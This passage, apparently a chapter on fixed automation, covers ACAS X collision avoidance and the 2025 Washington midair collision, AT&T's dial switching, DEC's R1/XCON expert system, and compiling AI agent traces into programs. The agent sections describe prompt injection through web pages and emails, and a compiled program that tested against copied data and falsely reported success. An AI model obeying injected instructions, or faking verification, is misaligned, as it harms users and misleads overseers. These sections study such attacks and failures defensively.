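Dangerous encounters are rare, so the engineers first fitted statistical models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, then used the models to generate realistic artificial encounters. Their main measure was the near midair collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Measuring an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters, so engineers sample the more dangerous encounters more often and correct the estimate for this. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning to search for the likeliest failures in prototypes of ACAS X.

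Flying with ACAS Xa, the airliner version, revealed problems that simulation had missed. Test crews found several performance problems in 279 scripted encounters. A further nine months of ordinary flying across the United States showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software still needed changes.

Simulations and test flights cover only a sample of encounters, while a proof can cover every encounter that meets its assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) judged it infeasible to verify the whole system directly, because the core table has 29,212,664 regions between grid points and produces at least half a trillion cases. Instead, they proved which advisories are safe from which positions. An advisory is safe if no permitted way of following it leads to a near midair collision.

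A command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, illustrates such a region. The ACAS X specification allows the pilot five seconds to respond, followed by an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. At that minimum acceleration, the aircraft reaches the target rate in 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to reach 100 feet. When both aircraft start level at the same height and the other flies straight on, the command is certain to work only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before they are within 500 feet horizontally.

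Earlier proofs by Platzer and other colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies straight. Even under that assumption, they found encounters in which the advice from a development version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may turn, climb or descend, perhaps out of confusion, and proved that the pilot who receives the advisory has a winning strategy. They still had to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft.

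Even a proved condition must be rewritten before an aircraft can use it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes two formulas for the same safe region. One has a clear intent and is easier to use in a proof, but is too slow to evaluate in flight. The other divides space into separate cases, which a controller can compute quickly.

The drone version, ACAS Xu, shows why engineers have to check the exact tool they deploy. It can command turns as well as climbs, and its horizontal table has seven state variables. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that either proves a stated property of such a network or finds an input that violates it, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. For example, it can check whether the network ever gives a strong turn command when the other aircraft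 is far away. Such checks matter because imitation can introduce errors. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which a network gives unsafe advice in regions where the original table does not. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a branching structure of yes/no tests instead of using neural networks.

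### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried a collision warning system, TCAS, but the helicopter had none built in. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed what TCAS did.

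According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact. The alert did not include the helicopter's position, and the crew were busy with a difficult turn at night. They were also trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They did not see the helicopter until about a second before they hit it. TCAS never issued a resolution advisory, which they would have obeyed, because it blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

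TCAS worked as designed. Its designers had set the limit because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering commands in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which can help reduce these false alarms, but nobody had lowered the limit. This is an unusual kind of drift, because the limit stayed the same while the reason for it weakened.

ACAS Xa has the same limit. In simulations that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the investigation, it would have given the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no command. With the limit lowered to 300 feet, ACAS Xa reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90% compared with the existing TCAS. The same change to TCAS reduced the risk by more than 65%, so changing that one number provided much of the benefit without the optimised table. Putting the unfinished helicopter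 version, ACAS Xr, on the Black Hawk reduced the risk by more than 50% with the jet's equipment unchanged.

These figures describe variations on one encounter and assume that pilots follow commands within five seconds. They do not show how many needless commands a lower limit would produce at other airports. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026), a study for the standards committee considering the change, found that pilots unanimously favoured lower limits, provided that nuisance alerts near the ground did not increase significantly.

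The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofits for existing ones. It asked the FAA to study lower limits and, if they prove safe, to require them too. It also wanted ACAS Xr in all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once the standard is ready. Congress has focused on a related technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Blair (2026), in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*, reported an agreement on December 7 to require it by 2031. In the NTSB's simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, but it does not issue commands.

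### Answers to the five questions

The goal is narrow enough to specify. Each aircraft must stay out of a small cylinder of air around every other, with as few alerts as possible. Deciding how much safety to give up for fewer alerts was harder. Developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it, and had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations, but they could do all of this before anyone used it.

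Operating conditions hold for years, though not indefinitely. The physics of flight is stable, but traffic density, aircraft types and transponders change. Analysts can watch for such changes because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue a command. Even so, new versions are released very slowly. Work on the ACAS Xa standard began in 2013 and finished in 2018, but by January 2026 no aircraft was using the system in regular service, partly because European regulators did not accept it until March 2025. Simulations in FAA studies indicate that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% and cuts alerts by 65%, but only TCAS has a record of decades in service.

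Checking the tool takes far more work than handling any single encounter. The work is worthwhile because one table can serve thousands of aircraft and a crew has no time to work out the best response from scratch. Drexler's pattern of choosing a policy slowly and executing it quickly fits this case almost exactly.

Other parties do not adapt against the system, since no pilot gains from a collision. Two equipped aircraft even coordinate their escape.

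Exception handling is the weakest point. The equipment reliably detects that it is below 900 feet, then leaves the problem to the crew. Survival then depends on what the crew can see and how busy they are, and the system measures neither. These cases are not rare, because every landing passes through the blocked range.

### How much the division of work contributes

Midair collisions involving airliners and other large jets have become about a hundred times rarer per flight hour since 1970. They now happen about once in 650 million hours, or once every eight or nine years at current traffic levels. Collision avoidance systems are only the last of several safeguards that keep the rate this low. Route designers assign eastbound and westbound flights to different altitudes, and controllers separate most of the aircraft that still come near each other.

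The number of collisions is the number of encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, multiplied by the share that the last layer fails to resolve. If TCAS on both aircraft fails to resolve one in 62 of these encounters, controllers who allowed 62 times as many would cancel its benefit. Around Washington, the outer layers had been letting many close encounters through. Airplanes and helicopters came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, and TCAS issued about 15 commands a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. The NTSB put the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach first among the causes of the accident, along with the FAA's failure to review such routes and its overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

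So a large part of the success comes from how people separated the task from the rest of flying. The optimiser never has to decide where an aircraft should go, whether to land, or what a confused controller meant. The pilot returns the aircraft to its route. On a drone with no pilot, something else must return it without creating a new conflict, which Katz and colleagues list as an open problem. Driving is even less bounded, because no controller keeps other traffic away and the system has to handle the whole journey.

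## Telephone exchanges and computer orders: two older automations

Decades before ACAS X, American companies used fixed machinery to do skilled work. The telephone company AT&T replaced the people who connected local calls, and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) automated much of the work of turning customers' orders into machines its factory could build. Both tools succeeded, but the rule built into a telephone switch lasted for decades, while DEC needed a permanent staff to keep rewriting its program.

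### What the telephone operator did

In a manual exchange, a lamp on the switchboard showed an "A" operator that a caller was waiting. She asked for the number and sometimes connected the call herself, but more often passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour at peak times and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Other operators looked up numbers, built long-distance connections or helped callers who had asked for a wrong number.

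Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. In later versions, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. This is a very simple fixed policy, with one movement for each digit.

The switch took over ordinary local calls, while operators kept long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The switch could be simple partly because callers now did some of the operator's job. An operator could ask a caller to repeat a name or guess what he meant, but a dial accepts only digits, so callers had to find the number and enter it correctly.

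### Why AT&T needed until 1978

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and gave no better service than operators. The company changed its mind because its network grew. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion. Operators in large cities had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and the company's need for operators grew faster than its network. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt mechanical switching for local calls in large cities. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. About 32% of the Bell System, AT&T's national network, used dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, did not convert until June 1978.

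Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to the links between switching and the rest of the business. In cities with several exchanges, for example, people asked for a number by giving the exchange's name and four digits, but they couldn't dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial so callers could enter the first three characters of the name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire or replace exchange buildings, teach the public to dial, and find other ways to time calls and help confused callers. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, even though the company's costs were shifting from wages to equipment.

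Feigenbaum and Gross show with a small model how such links can block a useful machine. A firm has several activities, each of which needs a task of its own and also a task common to all of them, such as switching. Automating either task saves α/2 per unit of output. A further saving, β, comes from doing both tasks by the same method, whether manual or mechanical. The cost of one activity is then

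- 1 − β if people do everything,
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the common task,
- 1 − α − β if machines do everything.

With invented values of 0.3 for α and 0.2 for β, a firm that installed the switch and changed nothing else would raise its costs from 0.80 to 0.85. A complete conversion would cut them by more than a third, to 0.50, not counting the price of the equipment. The model assumes that matching methods save money, so only the historical record can show how much this mattered at AT&T.

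Interdependence explains the delay before 1919 better than the six decades that followed, because by 1919 AT&T knew what it had to change. The paper attributes the later delay to the size of local markets. A switch had a large fixed cost, and its main benefit was to limit the complexity of serving many subscribers, a problem village exchanges did not have. Some independent companies had bought Strowger's system early on for small rural exchanges, but they did so because they found it hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

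To measure what happened to the workforce, Feigenbaum and Gross searched old newspapers, which nearly always announced when a town would start dialling. They reviewed more than 26,000 pages, added a company list of large cities, and matched the dates to complete US census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample had 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census. They compared employment changes in the converted cities with those elsewhere, allowing for city size and statewide trends.

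Conversion cut the number of operators by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had forecast a fall of 70–80%, but they made that forecast when recommending the switch for large cities, and the census figures include operators who handled long-distance calls and enquiries. After conversion, telephone companies also employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians.

In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) examined what happened to the women who did this work or would have done it. Young women who entered the labour market after a city converted were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working.

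A frozen tool could handle the switching itself with little difficulty. A telephone number specifies exactly which line the caller wants, and a new subscriber needs a new line and a directory entry but no new rule. AT&T could compare the equipment with its operators on speed and errors before installing it. A caller who reached the wrong house knew at once and could ask an operator for help. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, hobbyists exploited the network's fixed rules to place free long-distance calls by imitating the 2,600-hertz tone that marked a line as idle. This weakness lasted until the company stopped sending such signals over the voice channel.

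### Routine work, and why the idea has aged

Economists would call connecting a local call a routine task. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) define a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and as non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. They classify record-keeping and repetitive assembly as routine, and managing people, legal writing and driving a truck as non-routine. Using American data from 1960 to 1998, they found that industries that adopted computers faster moved more of their labour from routine tasks to non-routine thinking.

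The telephone exchange fits this account well, since the switch took over the connections and operators kept helping callers who did not know what to ask for. However, the definition is out of date as a guide to what machines can do. Autor and his co-authors gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as examples of non-routine tasks. Neural networks now do both, because training can produce a working rule that no person could have written. The network's weights can then stay fixed during use, so a non-routine task may still suit a frozen tool.

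Conversely, people can write down every rule of a task and still have to rewrite many of them within the year, as DEC did with its order checker.

### How R1 configured a computer

DEC let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors corrected the orders and drew the diagrams that technicians used for assembly. DEC tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this job. In the autumn of 1978 it approached researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where John McDermott built an expert system called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON. An expert system is a program that applies rules learned from human specialists.

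According to McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981), R1 keeps a list of facts about the order and the part of the design it has finished. On each cycle, it compares the list with the conditions of all its rules and selects one rule whose conditions hold. If one applicable rule uses all the facts that another uses, plus others, R1 selects the more specific rule. It then carries out the rule's actions, which change the list, and starts the next cycle.

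The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes, gives an English version of a rule with 14 conditions. Its main content is roughly this:

- *If* the current step is placing parts in cabinets, the computer is not one of five named models, a disk drive of type RL02 still needs a place, the ordinary cabinets have no disk space left, and the top space in an unused disk cabinet is free,
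- *then* put the drive in that space, record its connection to its controller, and label it on the diagram.

The drive goes at the top because its disk is removable. The rule is easy to understand, but a person would need to know a great many such details to configure a whole computer.

A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three ways to continue at each. That makes around 10^477 paths, far too many to search. McDermott found that R1 did not need to search them, because it never had to undo a step if it placed the components in a suitable sequence and had enough knowledge to choose correctly each time. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) contrasts this with programs that explore several hypotheses until one works.

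### Accuracy, growth and upkeep

DEC tested R1 in late 1979 on 50 recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than human configurers worked out. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980. The former technical editor for that model of computer supervised R1 and checked its diagrams before technicians used them.

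Staff expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly, but between May and December 1980, factories sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of similar size, two of which were not R1's fault: mistakes in the data entered and confusion by the person reporting. If each of these orders had one report, the program or its component data was wrong on roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott attributed the problems to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%.

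The errors shrank because people kept working on the program. DEC set up a group of 12: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's procedures. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in R1's language. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the company could not simply use the system as the university had designed it, and that the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over its maintenance. DEC later trained such staff with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

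The rule count grew throughout the 1980s. The later figures come from KubeDojo's history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott; from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987); and from the Auckland notes.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
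| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

Some of this growth came from a wider job. R1 began with a single model of computer and by late 1983 could configure every DEC system that sold in significant volume. Yearly turnover is better evidence of how quickly existing rules went out of date. Soloway and colleagues put it at about half of the rules, and Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 60 a week.

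The break-even calculation for frozen tools shows that a tool needing lengthy recertification after every change would be unworkable at that pace. DEC could change its system that often because a faulty diagram led to rework and delay rather than disaster, and people at the factory were there to notice the fault. According to the Auckland notes, DEC said the system saved it around $40 million a year in the cost of mistakes.

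### Programs that are never finished

*Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) offers an explanation for why R1's designers could not leave. What Lehman called an S-program, such as one that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers, has an exact specification. It is finished once it is correct, and anyone who wants something else wants a different program. An E-program is embedded in a human activity. People change how they work once they have it, and then want it to do something different. Lehman held that such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful, and that it grows more complex unless somebody works to simplify it. He placed chess programs in a middle class, P-programs, because the rules of chess are exact but a practical program can only approximate perfect play.

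R1's second year fits Lehman's description closely. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could while somebody asked the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams showed a complete machine, which the factory was not ready to build. The developers changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them. The factory then asked for a way to handle customers with special requirements, and DEC's plan to use R1 in sales offices created a need for floor plans.

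These three additions took about 250 rules. Another 100 or so supplied missing knowledge identified through the problem reports. So most of the 350 rules that R1 gained between June and December 1980 gave it new abilities instead of correcting its performance of the original task. Testing against the 1979 specification would not have revealed the need for these new abilities.

Changes in DEC's product range would have required constant updates even without new requests. DEC handled some of these changes by updating a database of components, which grew from 420 descriptions in September 1979 to 5,500 by November 1983. But a new component could also bring new constraints on where it could go, and those belonged in the rules. The disk-drive rule excludes five computer models by name, so each time DEC launched another model, somebody had to decide whether to add it to the list. Adding a subscriber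 to a telephone exchange required no such decision.

The growing number of rules also made each change harder. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1, removing redundant rules and replacing groups of special-case rules with general ones. The rewrite took about four person-months. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it had become increasingly difficult to change, so by then DEC was writing a successor in a new language, RIME.

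DEC's order checker was therefore a frozen tool between releases, and it later became fairly accurate, but its designers had to keep revising it. AI agents could probably write many of the rules today. They would still need to learn about each new product from the engineers who designed it, and to learn from factory staff that they did not always want a complete diagram.

### The people who keep the hard cases

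The machinery left operators and technical editors with the work it could not do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this is often a badly designed job. Designers automate the parts of a task that they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch for rare failures, although people cannot stay alert for long when little is happening, and take over when one occurs. An experienced operator may by then have lost the skill through lack of practice, and a newer one may never have had it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training.

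Later evidence supports her more on some skills than on others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

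Some doctors may lose skill within months of starting to work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may account for some of the fall.

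AT&T's experience partly supports Bainbridge. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the average age of operators rose after a city converted, which they took as a sign that the remaining calls demanded more skill or experience. The average may also have risen because the companies stopped hiring young women. In either case, the operators who stayed were unlikely to lose their skill, because each exchange received awkward calls from thousands of subscribers and an information operator dealt with them all day. Pilots, by contrast, meet only the failures of their own aircraft and may go years without a serious one.

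At DEC, former technical editors became reviewers and mentors for the R1 program, according to KubeDojo. They could spot a bad diagram because they had once drawn such diagrams themselves, but with R1 in use, their successors would not get that practice. Remote helpers for driverless cars are more like the information operators than the DEC editors, since each helper can take difficult cases from many vehicles.

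## Routine tasks on websites and in offices

At DEC, researchers had to learn how technical editors worked before they could write a program to do the job. An AI agent can instead start by doing an office job a few times, and then it or another agent writes a program that does the job from then on. Engineers call this compilation, by analogy with compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run directly. In 2026 several groups measured how often it succeeds on small jobs such as adding a contact, sorting support tickets or moving an alarm.

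### Turning an agent's work into a program

An agent that uses a website or an app normally works in a loop. It reads the screen, a language model chooses the next click or keystroke, and the agent reads the screen again. If someone asks it every week to move an alarm, it repeats the whole loop each time, although the steps hardly change. A compiler instead turns the request, or records of earlier successful runs, into a program that carries out the steps. The model no longer chooses the next step, though the program may still call it to answer a narrow question.

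*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) builds such programs from three kinds of step. Some steps are ordinary code, such as fetching the list of alarms or subtracting 40 minutes. In others, a model chooses from a closed list, for example which of the phone's alarms the user means. In the rest, a model writes free text, which can never determine which step comes next. A reviewer can therefore see every possible route through the program before it runs.

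The method was tested in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, on three kinds of request: following artists of a given genre, moving one alarm and switching off the others, and removing songs by release date. The compiler worked from 46 recorded runs. On 30 new cases, its programs succeeded every time and the agent succeeded 29 times. The programs' median run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for the agent, and cost about a hundredth as much. The program for removing songs needed no model. But the new cases differed from the recorded ones only in their data, such as the user's songs and the dates, and the recorded runs already covered every form of the request.

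The compiler needs records that show what can vary from one request to the next. From a single run, it produced an alarm program that solved four of ten cases and a song program that solved two of ten, because one run doesn't show that the next user may want the alarm later instead of earlier. With three runs, both programs solved all ten cases.

Checking also went wrong during development, when one compilation copied the artists it had seen in the records, ran its program against the copy and reported success. García-Carrasco and colleagues then required programs to get their data from the real system.

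### How many requests allow a program in advance

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should write the whole program before they look at any page, an approach they call compile-and-execute. Their main reason is security. A shop's page mixes the shop's own text with reviews and advertisements by strangers, any of which may contain instructions aimed at an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that chooses its next action after reading the page may obey these instructions, but they cannot add a new action to a program that is already complete. Attackers can still corrupt the program's data. If the program uses a model to judge whether a code change is sound and merges it if so, a planted comment may win approval for a bad change, but it cannot make the program send money. Freezing therefore gives some protection against people who adapt to the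 tool, although they can still look for weak points in the steps it contains.

Piet and colleagues estimated how much web work would fit this design by examining the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. For each task, they asked whether someone with only the request and a full description of the site's operations could write a program to carry it out. One of six annotators labelled each site's tasks, and then all six reviewed the labels together.

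| Site | Tasks | Ordinary code is enough | A model must also read or judge something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 204 | 91% | 9% |
| Online shop | 192 | 80% | 20% |
| Shop administration | 184 | 82% | 18% |
| Forum | 129 | 82% | 18% |
| Map | 128 | 79% | 21% |
| Encyclopedia | 23 | 9% | 91% |
| All | 860 | 81% | 19% |

Typical tasks in the last column are deleting negative reviews, which requires judging their tone, and finding the "Liberty Bell city", which requires knowing that the bell is in Philadelphia. The annotators found no task that would require a new plan partway through.

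Nobody ran an agent for this study, so the table shows which tasks a program could do, not how often an AI would write a correct one. The table also assumes that every site offers a complete, well-documented interface for programs. The forum's existing interface has 16 operations and supports only 33% of the 129 forum tasks. Developers can fill the gaps with code that operates the web page, but somebody must repair that code when the page changes.

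The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A benchmark needs results it can score, so its requests state the whole goal at the start. Piet and colleagues give a counterexample from outside the benchmark: "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them". This task clearly resists separation, because the senders have not yet decided what to ask for at design time. One may want a refund and another an explanation of last quarter's figures. A program can fetch the emails and have a model list the action items, but it cannot contain the actions themselves. Acting on emailed requests also removes the protection against prompt injection, since anybody who can send an email can give the agent work.

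A company could build a separate program for each of its most common requests, such as refunds, and use a model only to send each email to the right one. Emails that fit none of the programs would still need a person or an agent. Their share depends on what emails the company receives, and WebArena doesn't measure it.

A small unexpected detail can make a program fail even when the request is fully stated. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, a search for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing because the project's description omits the word "tracker". An agent would try a shorter search, but a program does so only if its author thought of that case. Piet and colleagues suggest that a program that hits an error should stop and report it, or that the compiler, without reading the page, should write a new program from the error code and the user's clarification. A third possibility is to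 let an agent with fewer permissions take over once the user agrees. All three options work only if someone is available to respond.

### Whether the programs work, and when they pay

In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to compile seven tasks with each of three models: GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. Four tasks used phone apps, two used office software and one was posting a comment on a forum. A program passed verification if it could repeat the three recorded tasks from which the model had built it, and the model could repair it up to nine times. Of 20 recorded attempts, 11 passed. None of the models produced a working program for saving a marker on a map. Chance also played a part, as two DeepSeek attempts at the contact task failed before a third succeeded.

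Six verified phone programs were each tested against the agent on 30 new inputs. The programs succeeded 178 times in 180 and the agent 157 times. All 23 of the agent's failures came from two of the six pairings of task and model: 16 from calendar entries with GLM and 7 from note deletion with DeepSeek. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that the models failed to compile. It is good evidence that a verified program is dependable under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence that compiling makes office work more reliable in general. Stronger models might compile more of the tasks, or make fewer mistakes as agents.

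The saving depends on a few quantities. Let c be the average cost of having the agent do the task once. Running the program costs p, mainly for a model call that picks out details such as the contact's name, and with probability q the program fails and the agent has to do the task after all. The average saving per use is then

s = (1 − q)c − p,

and a program that cost C to compile pays for itself after C/s uses.

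Ming and colleagues measured these costs in tokens, the small units of text that models process, weighted by price. The GLM agent used about 98,700 tokens to add a contact, while its program used 425. Compiling the program took 137,000 tokens, so it broke even after 1.4 uses. The DeepSeek agent used only 10,800 tokens to delete a note, and compiling that program took 156,000, so it needed 15.5 uses to break even. The other verified programs broke even between these two points. Including the tokens from the three recorded runs raises the range to between 4.4 and 18.7 uses.

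García-Carrasco and colleagues reported that programs took longer to recover their cost, at 31 to 50 uses, but they included the cost of 14 to 17 recorded runs for each program. Three runs would have been enough in their tests. With three runs and the same compiling cost, the programs would have recovered their cost after roughly 15 to 35 uses.

These figures leave out failed attempts, which can be expensive. DeepSeek's failures had a median cost of 1.7 million tokens, over six times that of its successes, though the tasks it failed may simply have been harder. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, there are on average 1/r − 1 failures before a success. With F as the cost of a failure, the expected price of a working program is

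B = C + (1/r − 1)F.

A program also has a limited life. Suppose that on each use there is a probability h that a change in the interface has broken it for good. It then lasts 1/h uses on average, and the agent has to step in on the last of them. The saving per use falls to

s′ = c − p − [h + (1 − h)q]c,

and compiling is worthwhile only if s′/h is greater than B.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent costs 100 per task, compiling a program costs 500, and the program costs 1 per use and never fails on an unchanged interface. If nothing ever changes, the program pays for itself on its sixth use. If it breaks once in ten uses on average, it saves 89 per use and 890 over its life, which still exceeds the cost of compiling it. If it breaks once in four, it saves only 296 in total and loses money. If half of all attempts to compile fail, at a cost of 1,000 each, the expected cost of a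 working program rises to 1,500, so even one that lasts ten uses loses money. The break-even example for frozen tools in general counted the days between breaking changes, but for an office task the result depends on how often somebody uses the program in those days.

Ming and colleagues simulated their system, PACE, which compiles a program only when its likely future use justifies the expense. They used hospital records, a business-process log and two streams of Wikipedia edits to set the order in which different kinds of work arrived, then applied their measured costs to that work. PACE reduced total cost by 17.3% compared with always using the agent. A working program saved at least 93% on every use, but much of the work did not recur often enough to be worth compiling. On the hospital records, PACE cost slightly more than the agent alone.

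### When the screen changes

Ming and colleagues ran their verified phone programs under nine changes to the phone. Changes in appearance, such as larger text, a dark theme or French menus, did little harm. Programs written by two of the models had an average failure rate of zero, and those written by the third had a rate of 10%. Interruptions, such as a low-battery warning or a permission request, made the programs fail between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. People close such windows almost without noticing. A designer could add a rule to close them, but would first have to anticipate them, and a permission request may need a real decision.

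Many failures produced no error message. The programs raised an error in 58% to 87% of all failures in these tests, depending on the model, and otherwise finished with the wrong result. These figures include some failures on an unchanged phone. GLM's contact program had succeeded on all 30 new inputs, but it failed every time on a rebuilt copy of the same simulated phone, where the on-screen keyboard stayed open and hid the phone number field. The program typed the number into the next field it could find, which was for the type of phone, and continued.

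Handing a task over to an agent works much better when the program detects that something is wrong. In a small test with a web calendar, Ming and colleagues renamed the submit button or opened a window in front of the form. The program raised an error in all eight runs, and an agent continued from the screen where the program had stopped. Seven of the eight events ended up in the calendar correctly.

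Verification is also easier in a laboratory than in an office. The experiments could reset every app to its starting state and inspect the result automatically. A company that wants to compile its invoicing needs a copy of its accounts to test on safely and a reliable way to tell whether an invoice is right. If no such check exists, building one may cost more than compiling the program. Somebody must also maintain the check, so a system with AI-written rules still needs upkeep, as DEC's order checker did.

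### Repeatable answers and short rules

An agent's work should be easy to compile if the agent always gives the same answer to the same question. *Auto*, whose compiler hands unfamiliar cases back to the original agent, tested this. Its developers were studying their own product, on tasks they had designed. They recorded 560 steps of office work, with every input appearing at least twice, and 87.1% of the steps gave identical output each time. Sorting support tickets, extracting fields from text and routing requests under a policy always gave identical output, but free-text summaries did so only 17.5% of the time.

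The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of work. Summaries made up a seventh of the recorded steps. If they had made up half, and each kind of step had kept the same rate, the overall figure would have been about 58%.

Differences in wording do not always matter, so the developers also had a language model judge whether compiled summaries meant the same as the originals. It judged that only 17 of 40 (42.5%) did, well short of the 80% the developers had required in advance.

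More surprisingly, the compiler could not produce a program for the extraction task, even though the task was 100% repeatable. The task's output was a record with several named fields. The compiler's first method searched through programs in a small language that had no way to build such a record. The second used a language model, which proposed a program that returned the same answer for every input, and the checker rejected it. The third, a decision tree, could produce only single labels. A better compiler might well succeed, so this failure does not prove that the task has no compact program.

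Ginsberg's counting argument about robots also applies to repeatable office work. If a clerk sorts forms with 20 yes/no boxes into two trays, there are 2^1,048,576 possible sorting rules. The clerk could follow any of them consistently, but nearly all of them can't be written as a program much shorter than the complete list of answers.

Many office rules are short because people had to learn them, but there may be no accurate rule for judging whether a customer sounds angry that is much smaller than a language model. A company can freeze a model that answers identically every time, but this doesn't produce a short rule that people can inspect. Rerunning old inputs also reveals little about how the tool will handle new ones, because a table of stored answers would pass that test perfectly and still have no answer for an unfamiliar ticket.

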